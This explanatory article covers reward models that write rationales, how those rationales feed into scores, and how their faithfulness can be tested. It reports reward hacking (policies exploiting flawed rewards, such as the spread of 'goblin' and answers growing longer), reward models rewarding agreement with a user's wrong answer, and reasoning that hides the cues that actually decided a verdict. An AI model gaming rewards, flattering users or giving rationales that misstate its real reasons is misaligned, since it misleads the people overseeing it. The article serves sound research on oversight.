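# Written rationales in reward models: what they reveal about scoring, and how far they can be trusted

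## Why is a reward model's score hard to inspect?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates the outputs of another model. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these ratings in training to make highly rated responses more likely. In the best-known version of this training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict which one they will pick, and the language model is trained on those predictions. Developers also use reward models outside training, to choose the best of several answers.

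The standard kind of reward model, called a scalar reward model, returns only a number. A generative reward model first writes text, usually its reasons, and then gives a verdict, which is either a score or a choice between two responses. The text is called a rationale, or a critique if it lists strengths and faults. (Researchers call a general language model prompted to do the same job an LLM judge.) Generative reward models have become popular, and one reason researchers give is that people can read the rationale. What a rationale might add depends on how a scalar model produces its score and what information is lost in the process.

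### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on human choices. Each record holds a prompt and two responses, one that an annotator preferred and one that the annotator rejected. Some projects collect finer grades, say from 1 to 5, but most then keep only the direction of the preference, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A dataset can include the annotator's reasons, but the usual pairwise format has no place for them. The labels are also not ground truth, because two reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward a confident answer that is wrong, a weakness that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as built into RLHF.

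To turn choices into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that a judge picks item *i* over item *j* with a probability equal to *i*'s share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as *e* raised to a score *r*, the formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

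Suppose a reward model gives one response 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first response is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 69%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference. A score of 1.2 on its own has no unit and no natural zero.

During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.37 if the annotator chose the first response and about 1.17 if they chose the second. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over many thousands of pairs. It can do this using any feature of the text that helps predict the choices, whether or not that feature has anything to do with quality.

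A reward model is a language model with a small final layer added, called the reward head. The language model reads the prompt and the response and produces a long list of numbers, its internal representation of the text. The reward head multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to produce the score. Anyone with the model can follow this arithmetic, but the numbers going into it have no labels such as "accuracy" or "politeness", and finding out what they stand for is a research problem in itself.

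The finished reward model then trains the policy, the standard name for the language model undergoing training. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward whatever scored well. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

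The objective has two terms, and neither includes reasons for the score. The first is the average score of the policy's responses *y* to prompts *x*. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, that grows as the policy π drifts away from a reference copy of itself.

### What the number hides

The gap of 0.8 could have many causes. The first response might be more accurate, longer, formatted as a list, or written in a more confident tone. Several of these differences usually occur together, and their effects can offset each other. With invented figures, accuracy might contribute 0.2 and length 0.6, or accuracy might contribute 1.1 and a hedging phrase subtract 0.3. The gap is the same in both cases, but only the first would worry a developer.

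In preference data, the quality of a response can be hard to separate from features such as its formatting. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one of the two responses used structured formatting such as lists, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. They may have chosen it because it was better or because they like lists. A model trained only on their choices has little evidence about which reason is right, and it can easily learn to prefer lists.

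A reward model's score can favor agreement with the user over correctness, and this bias has been well measured. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five scalar reward models on questions with known answers, mostly on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For each model, the study kept only the questions on which the right answer already got the highest score. It then added a wrong answer to the user's message, as the user's own suggestion, and scored the responses again. A model that tracked correctness would never score the user's wrong answer above the right one. The best of the five did so in 24% of cases and the worst in 63%. The worst was an older model, but a recent one from the Allen Institute for AI reached 58%. The rate could be higher or lower for open-ended requests, which have no answer key.

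A developer looking at the scores in that experiment would see nothing odd, because a score inflated by flattery has the same form as one earned by a correct answer. Experience with other reward models is also of limited help, because the direction of a bias can differ between models. Fein and colleagues found that the oldest of their five models favored long-winded answers, as reward models are commonly expected to do. Several newer ones penalized long-winded answers, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

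An error of this kind matters more in training than in grading a fixed set of responses, because the policy keeps producing new responses and moving toward the ones that score highest. It therefore tends to find whatever the reward model overrates. Exploiting these flaws to raise the reward without improving the output is called reward hacking. Wang and colleagues attribute it to compression. People want responses that are truthful, safe, useful and appropriate in tone, but the reward model combines all of this into one number, so very different behaviors end up with the same score. In their example, a flawed reward model gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. If the fabricated argument is easier to produce, training will favor it.

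In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found a mild case of answers getting longer without getting much better. They trained a small policy, Qwen3-4B, against an off-the-shelf scalar reward model. Its average answer grew from 274 to 331 words, while quality barely changed, from 4.24 to 4.29 on a ten-point scale. When they repeated the training with a reward model edited to depend less on superficial attributes, answers averaged 285 words and quality rose to 4.53. The pattern was weaker in a second policy, Llama-3.2-3B, whose answers grew from 301 to 318 words and improved somewhat in quality, from 3.85 to 4.02. A single AI evaluator gave all of the quality ratings, so the small differences deserve little weight, but the word counts don't depend on it.

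The same thing happens in commercial products. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%, and it kept rising in later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, that signal scored responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other responses to the same task. The policy learned to use the words even in conversations where the personality was switched off. Staff found the cause by comparing how each reward scored responses with and without the words. The error looked harmless, and it went unexplained inside the company that built the reward until the next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training. OpenAI did not specify whether the reward came from a scalar model or an LLM judge,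 so we can't tell from this episode whether a written rationale would have revealed the preference.

### Interpretability and auditability

People inspecting a reward model may want interpretability, which means understanding why the model gave a particular score, or auditability, which means being able to check, record and contest scores, even as an outsider. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that discussions of AI often blur the two. They define auditability as a system's capacity to undergo systematic, independent evaluation against standards set in advance, whether or not anyone can explain its workings. This requires documentation, data that an auditor can trace, and access to logs.

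A scalar reward model can meet that definition fairly well. The five models that Fein and colleagues tested are publicly available, so anyone can give them the same questions, obtain the scores and repeat the count of how often the scores favor agreeing with a mistaken user, without understanding how the models work internally. The reward behind the goblins could be checked in a similar way, but only by OpenAI's staff, who had the training outputs and the scores. Verma and colleagues point out that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, and that companies rarely share the results.

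Readable reasons do not by themselves make a system auditable. If a developer reads a persuasive critique, acts on it and never stores it, nobody else can check it. Rationales can make a score easier to contest, though, because they can give people something definite to dispute. Someone who thinks a response deserved better than 0.4 has little to argue with from the number alone, but if the rationale states that the response misquotes its source, they can look up the source.

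### The claim for written rationales

Supporters of generative reward models tend to argue that these models are easier to interpret. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 250 papers, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe the output of scalar models as opaque and prefer models that write critiques because this approach "exposes the rationale behind each judgment". An earlier survey, Wu's *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), calls critiques "more expressive and interpretable than scalar rewards". Research papers make similar claims in passing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) credits generative reward models with "greater interpretability and accuracy", and *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) says that explanatory text makes the judgments of its comparison models more transparent.

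Researchers test a reward model's accuracy on benchmarks, by counting how often its verdict matches a human preference or a known answer. They usually don't test interpretability, but assert it on the grounds that the model writes out its reasons. Pan and colleagues' first example is Con-J, a model that produces explanations along with its preferences. Producing explanations doesn't show that they account for the preferences, and some researchers doubt that they do. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), citing earlier work, warns of "post-hoc rationalization", in which the written reasoning defends a biased decision but did not produce it.

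A reward model that writes reasons still has to compress its judgment into a number, because the usual reinforcement learning algorithms need one. Wu concedes that critiques may need further processing before such an algorithm can use them. In that setup, the policy trains on the score and the rationale is for the people monitoring the process, so its value depends on what they can learn from it.

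The user-agreement experiment suggests that supporters of written rationales would have to show, above all, that the rationales are faithful, meaning that they name the factors that actually produced the verdict. A generative reward model might pick the right answer until the user suggests a wrong one, and then switch. If its rationale mentions the user's opinion, a reader can see what went wrong. If the rationale instead praises the wrong answer for its clear reasoning, it misleads the reader, who would be better off with only a number. A plausible rationale is poor evidence of faithfulness, since a good writer can produce plausible reasons for either choice. Better evidence would come from changing one factor at a time and checking whether the rationale mentions the factors that change the verdict.

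Supporters would also have to show that rationales help readers, for instance that people who see them catch more wrong verdicts than people who see only scores. For supporters to claim auditability as well, developers would have to store each rationale with its score and the version of the model that produced it. They would also have to give outsiders enough access to rerun the model and check whether it produces the same verdict for the same reasons.

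## How do reward models write rationales, and how does the score depend on them?

Generative reward models differ in which model writes the rationale and in what turns the text into a score. In all of the main designs, though, a response can affect its score in two ways. It can affect the score directly, when the model reads the response and reacts to features that the rationale may never mention. It can also shape the rationale, which then shapes the score. Suppose a response is very long and misquotes its source. A reward model might lower the score because the rationale points out the misquotation, or because the model responds directly to the length. Someone who sees only the rationale and the score can't tell which happened.

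### Critiques from another model

The simplest design uses two models. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had an ordinary language model, the critic, write one short paragraph on the helpfulness and correctness of each response. The critic received the prompt and that response, but not the annotator's preference. The researchers then added the critique after the response and trained a scalar reward model on the combined text. After training, the critic must still critique each new response before the scalar model can score it.

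The critic finishes before the scoring starts, so the critique can't be an after-the-fact justification of the score. It is an extra input to the scoring, not an account of it. Because the scalar model also receives the original response, it may rely on the critique heavily or hardly at all.

Ye and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 human comparisons, using three starting models and six critics. They tested these reward models mainly on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better, so guessing would score 50%. With LLaMA-2 7B, a small base model, accuracy on the reasoning questions was 55% without critiques, 75% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, a strong model at the time, and 43% with critiques from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the weakest critic.

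The critiques helped less when the starting model had already been through preference training. Cohere's Command R, one such model, scored 90% on the reasoning questions without critiques. All six critics lowered that score, to between 73% and 88%, though four of the six improved its score on trick questions. The benefit also shrank as training data increased. With critiques from the larger Command R+, training on 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 90,000 without critiques, but by 200,000 comparisons the two methods performed almost equally. With enough examples, a scalar model can apparently learn most of what these critiques provide from the responses themselves.

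The scalar model seems to combine the critic's opinion with other information, presumably from the response, rather than simply copy it. Ye and colleagues tested this by asking the critic, Command R+, to grade the responses itself from 0 to 10. It gave the better response a strictly higher grade in only 7% of the reasoning pairs, or 37% if it wrote a critique first. These figures understate the critic's ability, since a tie counts as a failure and ties are likely with whole-number grades. Still, a scalar model built on a 35-billion-parameter base reached 81% with critiques from the same critic, compared with 72% without them.

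### A critique and a separate scoring head

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes a single model that both writes critiques and scores responses. It has two output layers on top of a shared language model. The language-modeling head writes text in the usual way, and the reward head returns a number, as in a scalar model. Given a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the model first writes a critique *c*. The reward head then computes the score r(x, y, c) from all three.

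In the paper's illustration, a user asks how to improve reward models. According to the critique, the response's suggestions are correct but one idea is missing, and the reward is 0.379. A reader can judge whether this criticism is fair, but can't work out from the critique how much the missing idea lowered the reward, or why the reward is 0.379 rather than 0.5 or 0.2.

Training has three stages:

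1. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, writes a critique of every response in the training data, and the smaller model learns to reproduce these critiques.
2. The smaller model writes its own critiques of the same responses, and these replace the larger model's.
3. The developers add the reward head and train the whole model on its own critiques, using a loss with two parts.

For a preferred response *y⁺* and a rejected one *y⁻*, with critiques *c⁺* and *c⁻*, the loss in the third stage is

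$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,c^+) - r(x,y^-,c^-)\big) - \lambda\big[\log p(c^+ \mid x,y^+) + \log p(c^- \mid x,y^-)\big]$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), except that each score now also depends on a critique. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes the model for assigning low probability to the words of the critiques, so that it keeps its ability to write them.

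Neither term penalizes the model when the score doesn't follow from the critique. The critiques are fixed text by this stage, so the first term can only change how the model scores the text it is given and can't reward it for writing a more relevant critique. The model therefore learns to rank responses correctly and to write plausible critiques, even if its scores have little to do with those critiques.

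The reward head r(x, y, c) takes the response *y* as input along with the critique *c*, so it can still learn to reward lists directly, as a scalar model can, while the critique discusses accuracy. The critique could be a sensible assessment of the response and still leave out what produced the score.

A variant from Meta comes close to closing the direct route, at least on paper. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, treat the critique as a hidden step between the response and the preference. Writing *z* for a critique, they begin their derivation with

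$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sum_{z^+,z^-} P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid z^+,z^-,x)\; p(z^+ \mid y^+,x)\; p(z^- \mid y^-,x)$$

The first factor on the right contains the prompt and the two critiques, but neither response. In a model built exactly this way, the responses could affect the score only through the critiques. But in Critic-RM, the model that Yu and colleagues trained, the reward head takes both the response and the critique as input, as in Critique-out-Loud, so the response can also affect the score directly. They don't discuss the change, but a short critique leaves out much of what a response contains, and a scorer given only the critique would probably be less accurate.

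Critic-RM also doesn't use a larger teacher model. The model writes ten critiques of each response, each with a grade from 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues keep a pair of responses only if the one humans preferred has the higher average grade, and then use the same model either to pick the best critiques or to merge them into summaries. Training focuses first on writing critiques and later on scoring. The first filter only checks whether the grades agree with the human choice, so a critique that favors the right response for a bad reason can pass. The second step does assess the critiques, but it uses the same model that wrote them.

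Yu and colleagues also retrained the earlier designs on their own data, which allows a fairer comparison than the original papers do. On RewardBench, an ordinary scalar model scored 86.4%. Adding critiques from another model, as Ye and colleagues did, gave 87.3%, and Critique-out-Loud gave 87.6%. The two versions of Critic-RM reached 89.6% and 90.5%. With a strong 70-billion-parameter model and the same data, critiques added about one point in the two older designs.

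### Does the critique affect the score at all?

The reward head could ignore the critique. The best evidence from Critique-out-Loud on whether it does is an experiment in which Ankner and colleagues skipped the second stage of training. The reward head learned from the larger model's critiques but then had to score the smaller model's own critiques, which presumably differed in style and quality.

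In a best-of-16 test, a policy writes 16 answers to each request, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a judge compares that answer with one from a stronger model. Skipping the second stage cut the win rate in this test by 3.31 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter reward model and 1.56 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. It also cut accuracy on RewardBench by 5.60 and 3.03 points, respectively.

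These losses exceed the 1.84 and 0.89 points by which Critique-out-Loud had beaten an ordinary scalar model in the best-of-16 test, so at both sizes the mismatched version did worse than a model without critiques. The mismatch should have had little effect on a reward head that did not use the critiques.

The experiment is an imperfect test of this point because skipping the second stage changed the training of the entire model, including the part that writes critiques. Some of the loss may have come from worse critiques or from other changes in the shared weights. A cleaner test would replace only the critique, keeping the trained model and the response fixed.

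The results of Ye and colleagues also suggest that the critique's text affects the score. Their scalar model always received the response, so it could in principle have ignored a poor critique and done as well as it did without one, but with weak critics it often did worse. Some of the variation may be noise, since the training runs were short and the smallest model was sensitive to its settings, but differences of 10 or 20 points between critics are hard to explain if the text had no influence.

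Both studies therefore support the claim that the score is sensitive to the critique. That is a weaker claim than faithfulness, for two reasons. The first is that the critique may contribute only a small part of the score. Suppose one response outscores another by 0.8, and swapping their critiques reduces the gap to 0.5. If the effects add up, the responses contribute 0.65 to the original gap and the critiques contribute 0.15. The critiques affect the gap, but the first response would win without them.

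The second reason is that the score may depend on something in the critique other than its reasons. Warm critiques usually accompany good responses, and critiques that list many faults usually accompany bad ones, so a reward head can learn to use the tone or the number of complaints, regardless of what the complaints are. If a critique objects to a misquotation, and replacing that objection with an equally stern one about spelling doesn't change the score, then the misquotation wasn't the reason for the score. This could also explain why accuracy improves with better critiques, because a strong critic's overall tone is a better guide to quality than a weak critic's.

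Even if a reward model's score depended entirely on its written critique, the critique could still misreport what in the response led to the criticism. For example, the model might criticize an answer's accuracy because the answer is unusually long or disagrees with the user.

### Averaging over several critiques

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can write a different critique of the same response each time. Critique-out-Loud can exploit this by writing several critiques, scoring the response once with each, and averaging:

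$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x,y,c_i)$$

Suppose a reward model writes three critiques of the same answer and averages their scores. In the first, it praises the answer as clear and correct, and the score is 0.9. In the second, it reports a factual error, and the score is 0.2. In the third, it describes the answer as correct but incomplete, and the score is 0.4. The reward is (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.4)/3 = 0.5. No single critique explains that reward, and the first two contradict each other about whether the answer is correct. A developer who logged only one critique would have a misleading record. Logging all three with their scores would at least show the disagreement behind the moderate reward.

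Averaging scores over several critiques improves accuracy only modestly. Ankner and colleagues sampled up to 16 critiques per response and saw improvement only on reasoning questions, by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger. Averaging did not improve results in the best-of-n test. For the smaller model, the benefit was steady only on solutions of one or two sentences, and on longer ones accuracy fell once the number of critiques passed eight. Yu and colleagues saw somewhat larger gains with 32 critiques, of 0.9 and 0.5 points for their two versions. A developer who wants readable rewards could reasonably decide that a gain of half a point doesn't justify having 31 more critiques to read.

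### Reasons followed by a verdict in words

Many generative reward models have no reward head. They write their reasons and then a verdict, such as "A" or "B", as part of the same text. LLM judges work this way too. The model produces the text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the whole judgment *j* consists of tokens *j₁* to *j_T*, its probability is

$$P(j \mid x,y_a,y_b) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(j_t \mid x,y_a,y_b,j_{<t})$$

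where *j₍<t₎* stands for everything written before token *t*. The verdict comes near the end, so it can depend on all of the reasons. But *y_a* and *y_b*, the two responses, are also in the formula at every step. When the model writes "A", it still has access to both responses and can react to their length or formatting directly, just as a reward head can.

This design makes it easy to see when a verdict contradicts the reasoning before it, as when the model argues for B and then chooses A, whereas a numerical score such as 0.379 can hardly contradict a critique. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that when training gave no reward for the right verdict, the model produced verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. Agreement between the reasons and the verdict is less informative, because post-hoc rationalization would produce it too. Ruling out post-hoc rationalization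 takes evidence about what happens inside the model before it starts to write.

Some training methods teach models to write reasons for a known verdict. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) includes a prompt for generating rationales that states which response is better and asks the model to explain why. A reward model trained on such text writes its reasons before its verdict when in use, but it learned to write them from explanations composed after the verdict was known. Human explanations are an alternative. HelpSteer3, a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, includes written feedback from annotators, and *RRC* (2026) used it as the source of rationales for training generative reward models.

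Converting a verdict into a reward for the policy is a separate step that can add information missing from the rationale. Pan and colleagues describe one option, which is to use the probability that the model assigns to a token such as "yes", either after written reasoning or without any. Two verdicts with the same wording can then produce different rewards, such as 0.95 and 0.6, and the text may not reflect the difference. *RRC* tested several methods, including a probability-based one that removes the reasoning on the grounds that this makes the rewards more varied and more sensitive to how much better one response is than another.

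### Long reasoning trained on the verdict

In 2025 several groups began to train generative reward models by reinforcement learning. The model writes a judgment and receives a reward if its verdict matches the label. In *RM-R1* (2025), by Chen, Li and colleagues, the judgment follows a template. The model first classifies the request as "chat" or "reasoning". For reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and code, it solves the problem and compares the responses with its own solution. For chat, it writes a rubric of weighted criteria, justifies the rubric, and evaluates the responses against it.

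The paper's example is a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The model gives accuracy a weight of 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It then criticizes one response for listing symptoms that aren't typical of the disease, and chooses the other. Chen and colleagues describe this as faithful adherence to the rubric. The criticism is specific enough for a doctor to check. But the percentages, unlike the weights in a reward head, are never used in a calculation. The model writes "40%" as text and gives neither response an accuracy score to multiply by it. The true influence of accuracy on the choice could have been larger or smaller than 40%, or could have varied with the question.

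Training starts with about 8,700 sample judgments by other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts, and about a quarter of them reached the wrong verdict. For those, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the faulty draft along with the correct answer, and o3 wrote a corrected version. A sizable minority of the examples therefore came from a model that knew the answer in advance. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward of +1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one. The reward ignores the rubric and the evaluation entirely. (Some later methods reward the reasons as well.)

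Chen and colleagues removed roughly 30% of a popular preference dataset from their training data because every rejected response in that part contained a particular formatting marker and no preferred response did. Under this kind of reward, a model trained on that part could have earned +1 each time by looking for the marker, while writing a rubric about accuracy and clarity.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) takes a similar approach with fewer instructions. It uses the same +1 and −1 rewards but no sample judgments. It starts from models that already reason at length and lets them develop their own way of comparing responses. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model, DirectJudge, on the same data to give its verdict immediately. The table shows the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter versions on RewardBench.

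| Type of question | Verdict only (DirectJudge) | Reasons, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Chat, trick questions | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Overall | 90.4% | 91.2% |

Writing a rationale helped a lot in mathematics and code, where working through a problem can reveal an error that a quick reading would miss. On the chat questions it made the model slightly less accurate. So a model can judge most ordinary conversations about as well without writing anything, and in those cases the reasons may not have contributed to the verdict, even if they come first. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they trained a version of their model, RM-R1, only to give answers. That version scored 90.9% on RewardBench, against 91.4% for RM-R1. The gap was wider on RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors (75.4% against 79.1%),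 and on RMB, which covers a broader range of everyday tasks (65.9% against 73.0%).

The written work on a hard mathematics problem is therefore more likely to explain a verdict than a paragraph about tone, but it is also harder to read. Long reasoning includes false starts and changes of direction, and a reader may not be able to tell which step decided the verdict. In one example from *Reward Reasoning Model*, an instruction could mean either raising to a power or multiplying. The reasoning first favors the first response because a power is the more likely meaning, then switches to the second response because multiplication is more likely. The text gives arguments for both readings, with little more support for the final one than for the one it replaced.

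To train a policy, the researchers had it write eight answers to each question and compared each answer with four randomly chosen rivals. They converted the wins and losses into ratings using the Elo system from chess, and used these ratings to set the rewards. An answer's reward therefore depends on at least four separate judgments, as well as on how its rivals did in theirs. Because each rationale covers only one judgment, none of them explains the rating.

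In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) let the length of the reasoning affect the reward. They first trained their model on long examples. From ten attempts at each comparison, they chose the longest that reached the right verdict. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. When the model only names a winner, they divide the preference by the number of tokens in the reasoning. A win after 500 tokens counts as 1/500 and a win after 2,000 tokens as 1/2,000, before they rescale the rewards within each group of answers. They reason that long deliberation often signals a close call. That may be true on average, but a model can also reason at length about an easy case. Either way, the size of the reward depends on the length of the reasoning, which is not stated in the rationale. A second version of the model avoids this by stating how strong the preference is, on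 a scale with three grades in each direction.

Hong and colleagues' results also suggest that accuracy depends more on the length of the reasoning than on whether the model writes a rationale. They trained several reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter base on the same 6,000 comparisons. On RM-Bench, the scalar model scored 68.3%. Models that wrote short rationales scored 67.8% when trained on human explanations and 67.5% when trained on model-written ones. The long-reasoning model scored 75.1%, using about 1,800 tokens per comparison.

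### Where these designs stand in 2026

The accuracy figures from 2024 are now outdated. The larger Critique-out-Loud model scored about 83% on RewardBench, and by May 2025 the best scalar model in Chen and colleagues' comparison had reached 95%. Researchers have since moved to harder tests. In February 2026, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reported 84.6% for its best model, averaged over RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions. The same model scored 80.3% with outcome-only training, which rewards only the verdict, not the reasons.

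Scalar models, which give a score without writing anything, remain competitive. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests the scoring of long texts, found that most of the top performers were scalar. Generative models did better on its reasoning questions, where most scalar models reached only around 70% in mathematics. This matches the table above, where writing helps on problems that a model has to work through.

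The basic designs also have newer variants. *RightDiff* (2026), from November, compares its method with two groups of generative reward models: those trained to reason, including RM-R1, and those that judge by explicit rubrics. The model in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) evaluates AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, and returns its reasoning, a critique and a numerical score. The critique explains the score, and the agent can also use it to correct its mistakes.

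Some developers, by contrast, are cutting costs by having reward models write less. The model in *Reason Only When Needed* makes five quick attempts at a judgment and writes out its reasoning only if they disagree too much. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a single model that can switch between a fast scalar score and slow written reasoning. In *Z-Reward* (2026), a large model reasons about each image and produces a distribution of scores. A smaller model learns to predict that distribution directly, and it does the scoring in practice without writing any reasons. A developer who wants to know why one of these systems scored a particular response well may find no rationale to read, especially if the case was easy enough for the model to skip writing one.

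## When is a rationale faithful, and how can that be tested?

When people praise a reward model's rationale, they may mean any of five things:

- it convinces readers;
- it is true of the responses;
- it agrees with the reasons that human raters gave;
- it is consistent with its own verdict, so that anyone who accepted the reasons would make the same choice;
- it is faithful, so that the factors it names really did produce the verdict.

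A rationale can be convincing, true, consistent with the verdict and in line with human reasons, and still be unfaithful. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. Response A answers Canberra in a bulleted list of facts about the city, and response B answers Sydney in a paragraph. A reward model writes that A names the right city and B doesn't, and chooses A. Readers find this rationale convincing, its claim is true, the verdict follows from it, and human raters gave the same reason. The rationale is unfaithful because this model always chooses the response with a list, and would choose Sydney if the bullets were moved from A to B.

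A false rationale can also be faithful. A reward model might misread a response as containing a citation and prefer it for that reason. If the rationale praises the nonexistent citation, a developer who reads it learns what went wrong.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that a rationale that agrees with human reasons may not even support its own verdict. It can still rest on unsupported claims, and a rationale that differs from the human explanation can be valid. They instead split each rationale into separate claims and score whether the claims are sound, cover the important differences between the responses, and are enough to justify the verdict.

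To score that last part, they give each criterion a weight and assume the worst about anything the rationale leaves open. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4, and the rationale shows that A is far more accurate but doesn't mention clarity. B could be much clearer, so the guaranteed support for A is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is still positive. With the weights reversed it would be −0.2, and the rationale wouldn't justify choosing A even if every claim in it were true. The Canberra rationale would probably do well on all three scores, which compare the text with the responses and the verdict without rerunning the reward model to see what would change its choice.

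### A matter of degree

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition, that an explanation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The paper contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In its example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it.

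No rationale could meet this definition literally, because a paragraph can't reproduce the billions of calculations behind a verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that every explanation is an approximation and loses information, so researchers who look for inputs where it departs from what the model did will find some. They would rather measure how faithful explanations are for a given model, task or range of inputs, and decide when that is good enough. They consider it unproductive to keep proving that explanations aren't perfectly faithful. By this standard, a reward model's rationales could be faithful enough to rely on when it scores algebra, even if they are useless when it scores tone.

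A rationale can fall short by naming a factor that had no effect on the score or by omitting one that did affect it. The Canberra rationale does both. If accuracy and formatting had both affected the score, it would only have been incomplete, and researchers disagree about whether an incomplete rationale is unfaithful.

### Why reading is not enough

Suppose one reward model prefers accurate answers and another prefers lists. Asked about the capital of Australia, both choose A, and both could write the same rationale citing its accuracy. That rationale would be faithful from the first model but unfaithful from the second. No person or AI model could tell which was which from the text alone, because the two models differ only in how they would judge other responses and in what happens inside them.

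Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgment. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing explanations with reasons written by humans doesn't help either, because the human reasons describe what the model should have done, and developers also need explanations of wrong verdicts.

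An explanation that helps people may still not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the input, the rationale or the model's internal state and seeing what happens. They can also check whether the rationale helps someone predict verdicts that the model hasn't given yet.

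### Adding a cue

Turpin and colleagues introduced the cue test in 2023 for chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes the method. The experimenter adds a cue that pushes the model toward a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a set of worked examples in which the answer is always "A". If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning doesn't mention the cue, the reasoning counts as unfaithful. To test a reward model, an experimenter could label response B as the work of an expert, then check whether the verdict switches to B and whether the rationale mentions the label. Moving the label to response A should then reverse the effect.

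This test is useful because the experimenter knows one real cause of the switch, but it covers only the influences the experimenter thought to plant. A rationale that mentions every planted label could still omit length. Mentioning a cue also doesn't prove that it mattered, so the test has to compare verdicts with and without it. As models get better at ignoring planted cues, fewer verdicts switch, leaving fewer cases to measure.

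Later researchers tested newer models and unaltered prompts. Results are mixed for reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which studies LLM judges, cites work in which reasoning models seldom revealed hints that had clearly influenced them. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites another study in which they were much more faithful than ordinary models, though that study used only one kind of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents rare cases of misleading reasoning on naturally worded prompts with no planted hint. It concludes from them that reasoning text is better for flagging unreliable outputs than for certifying good ones.

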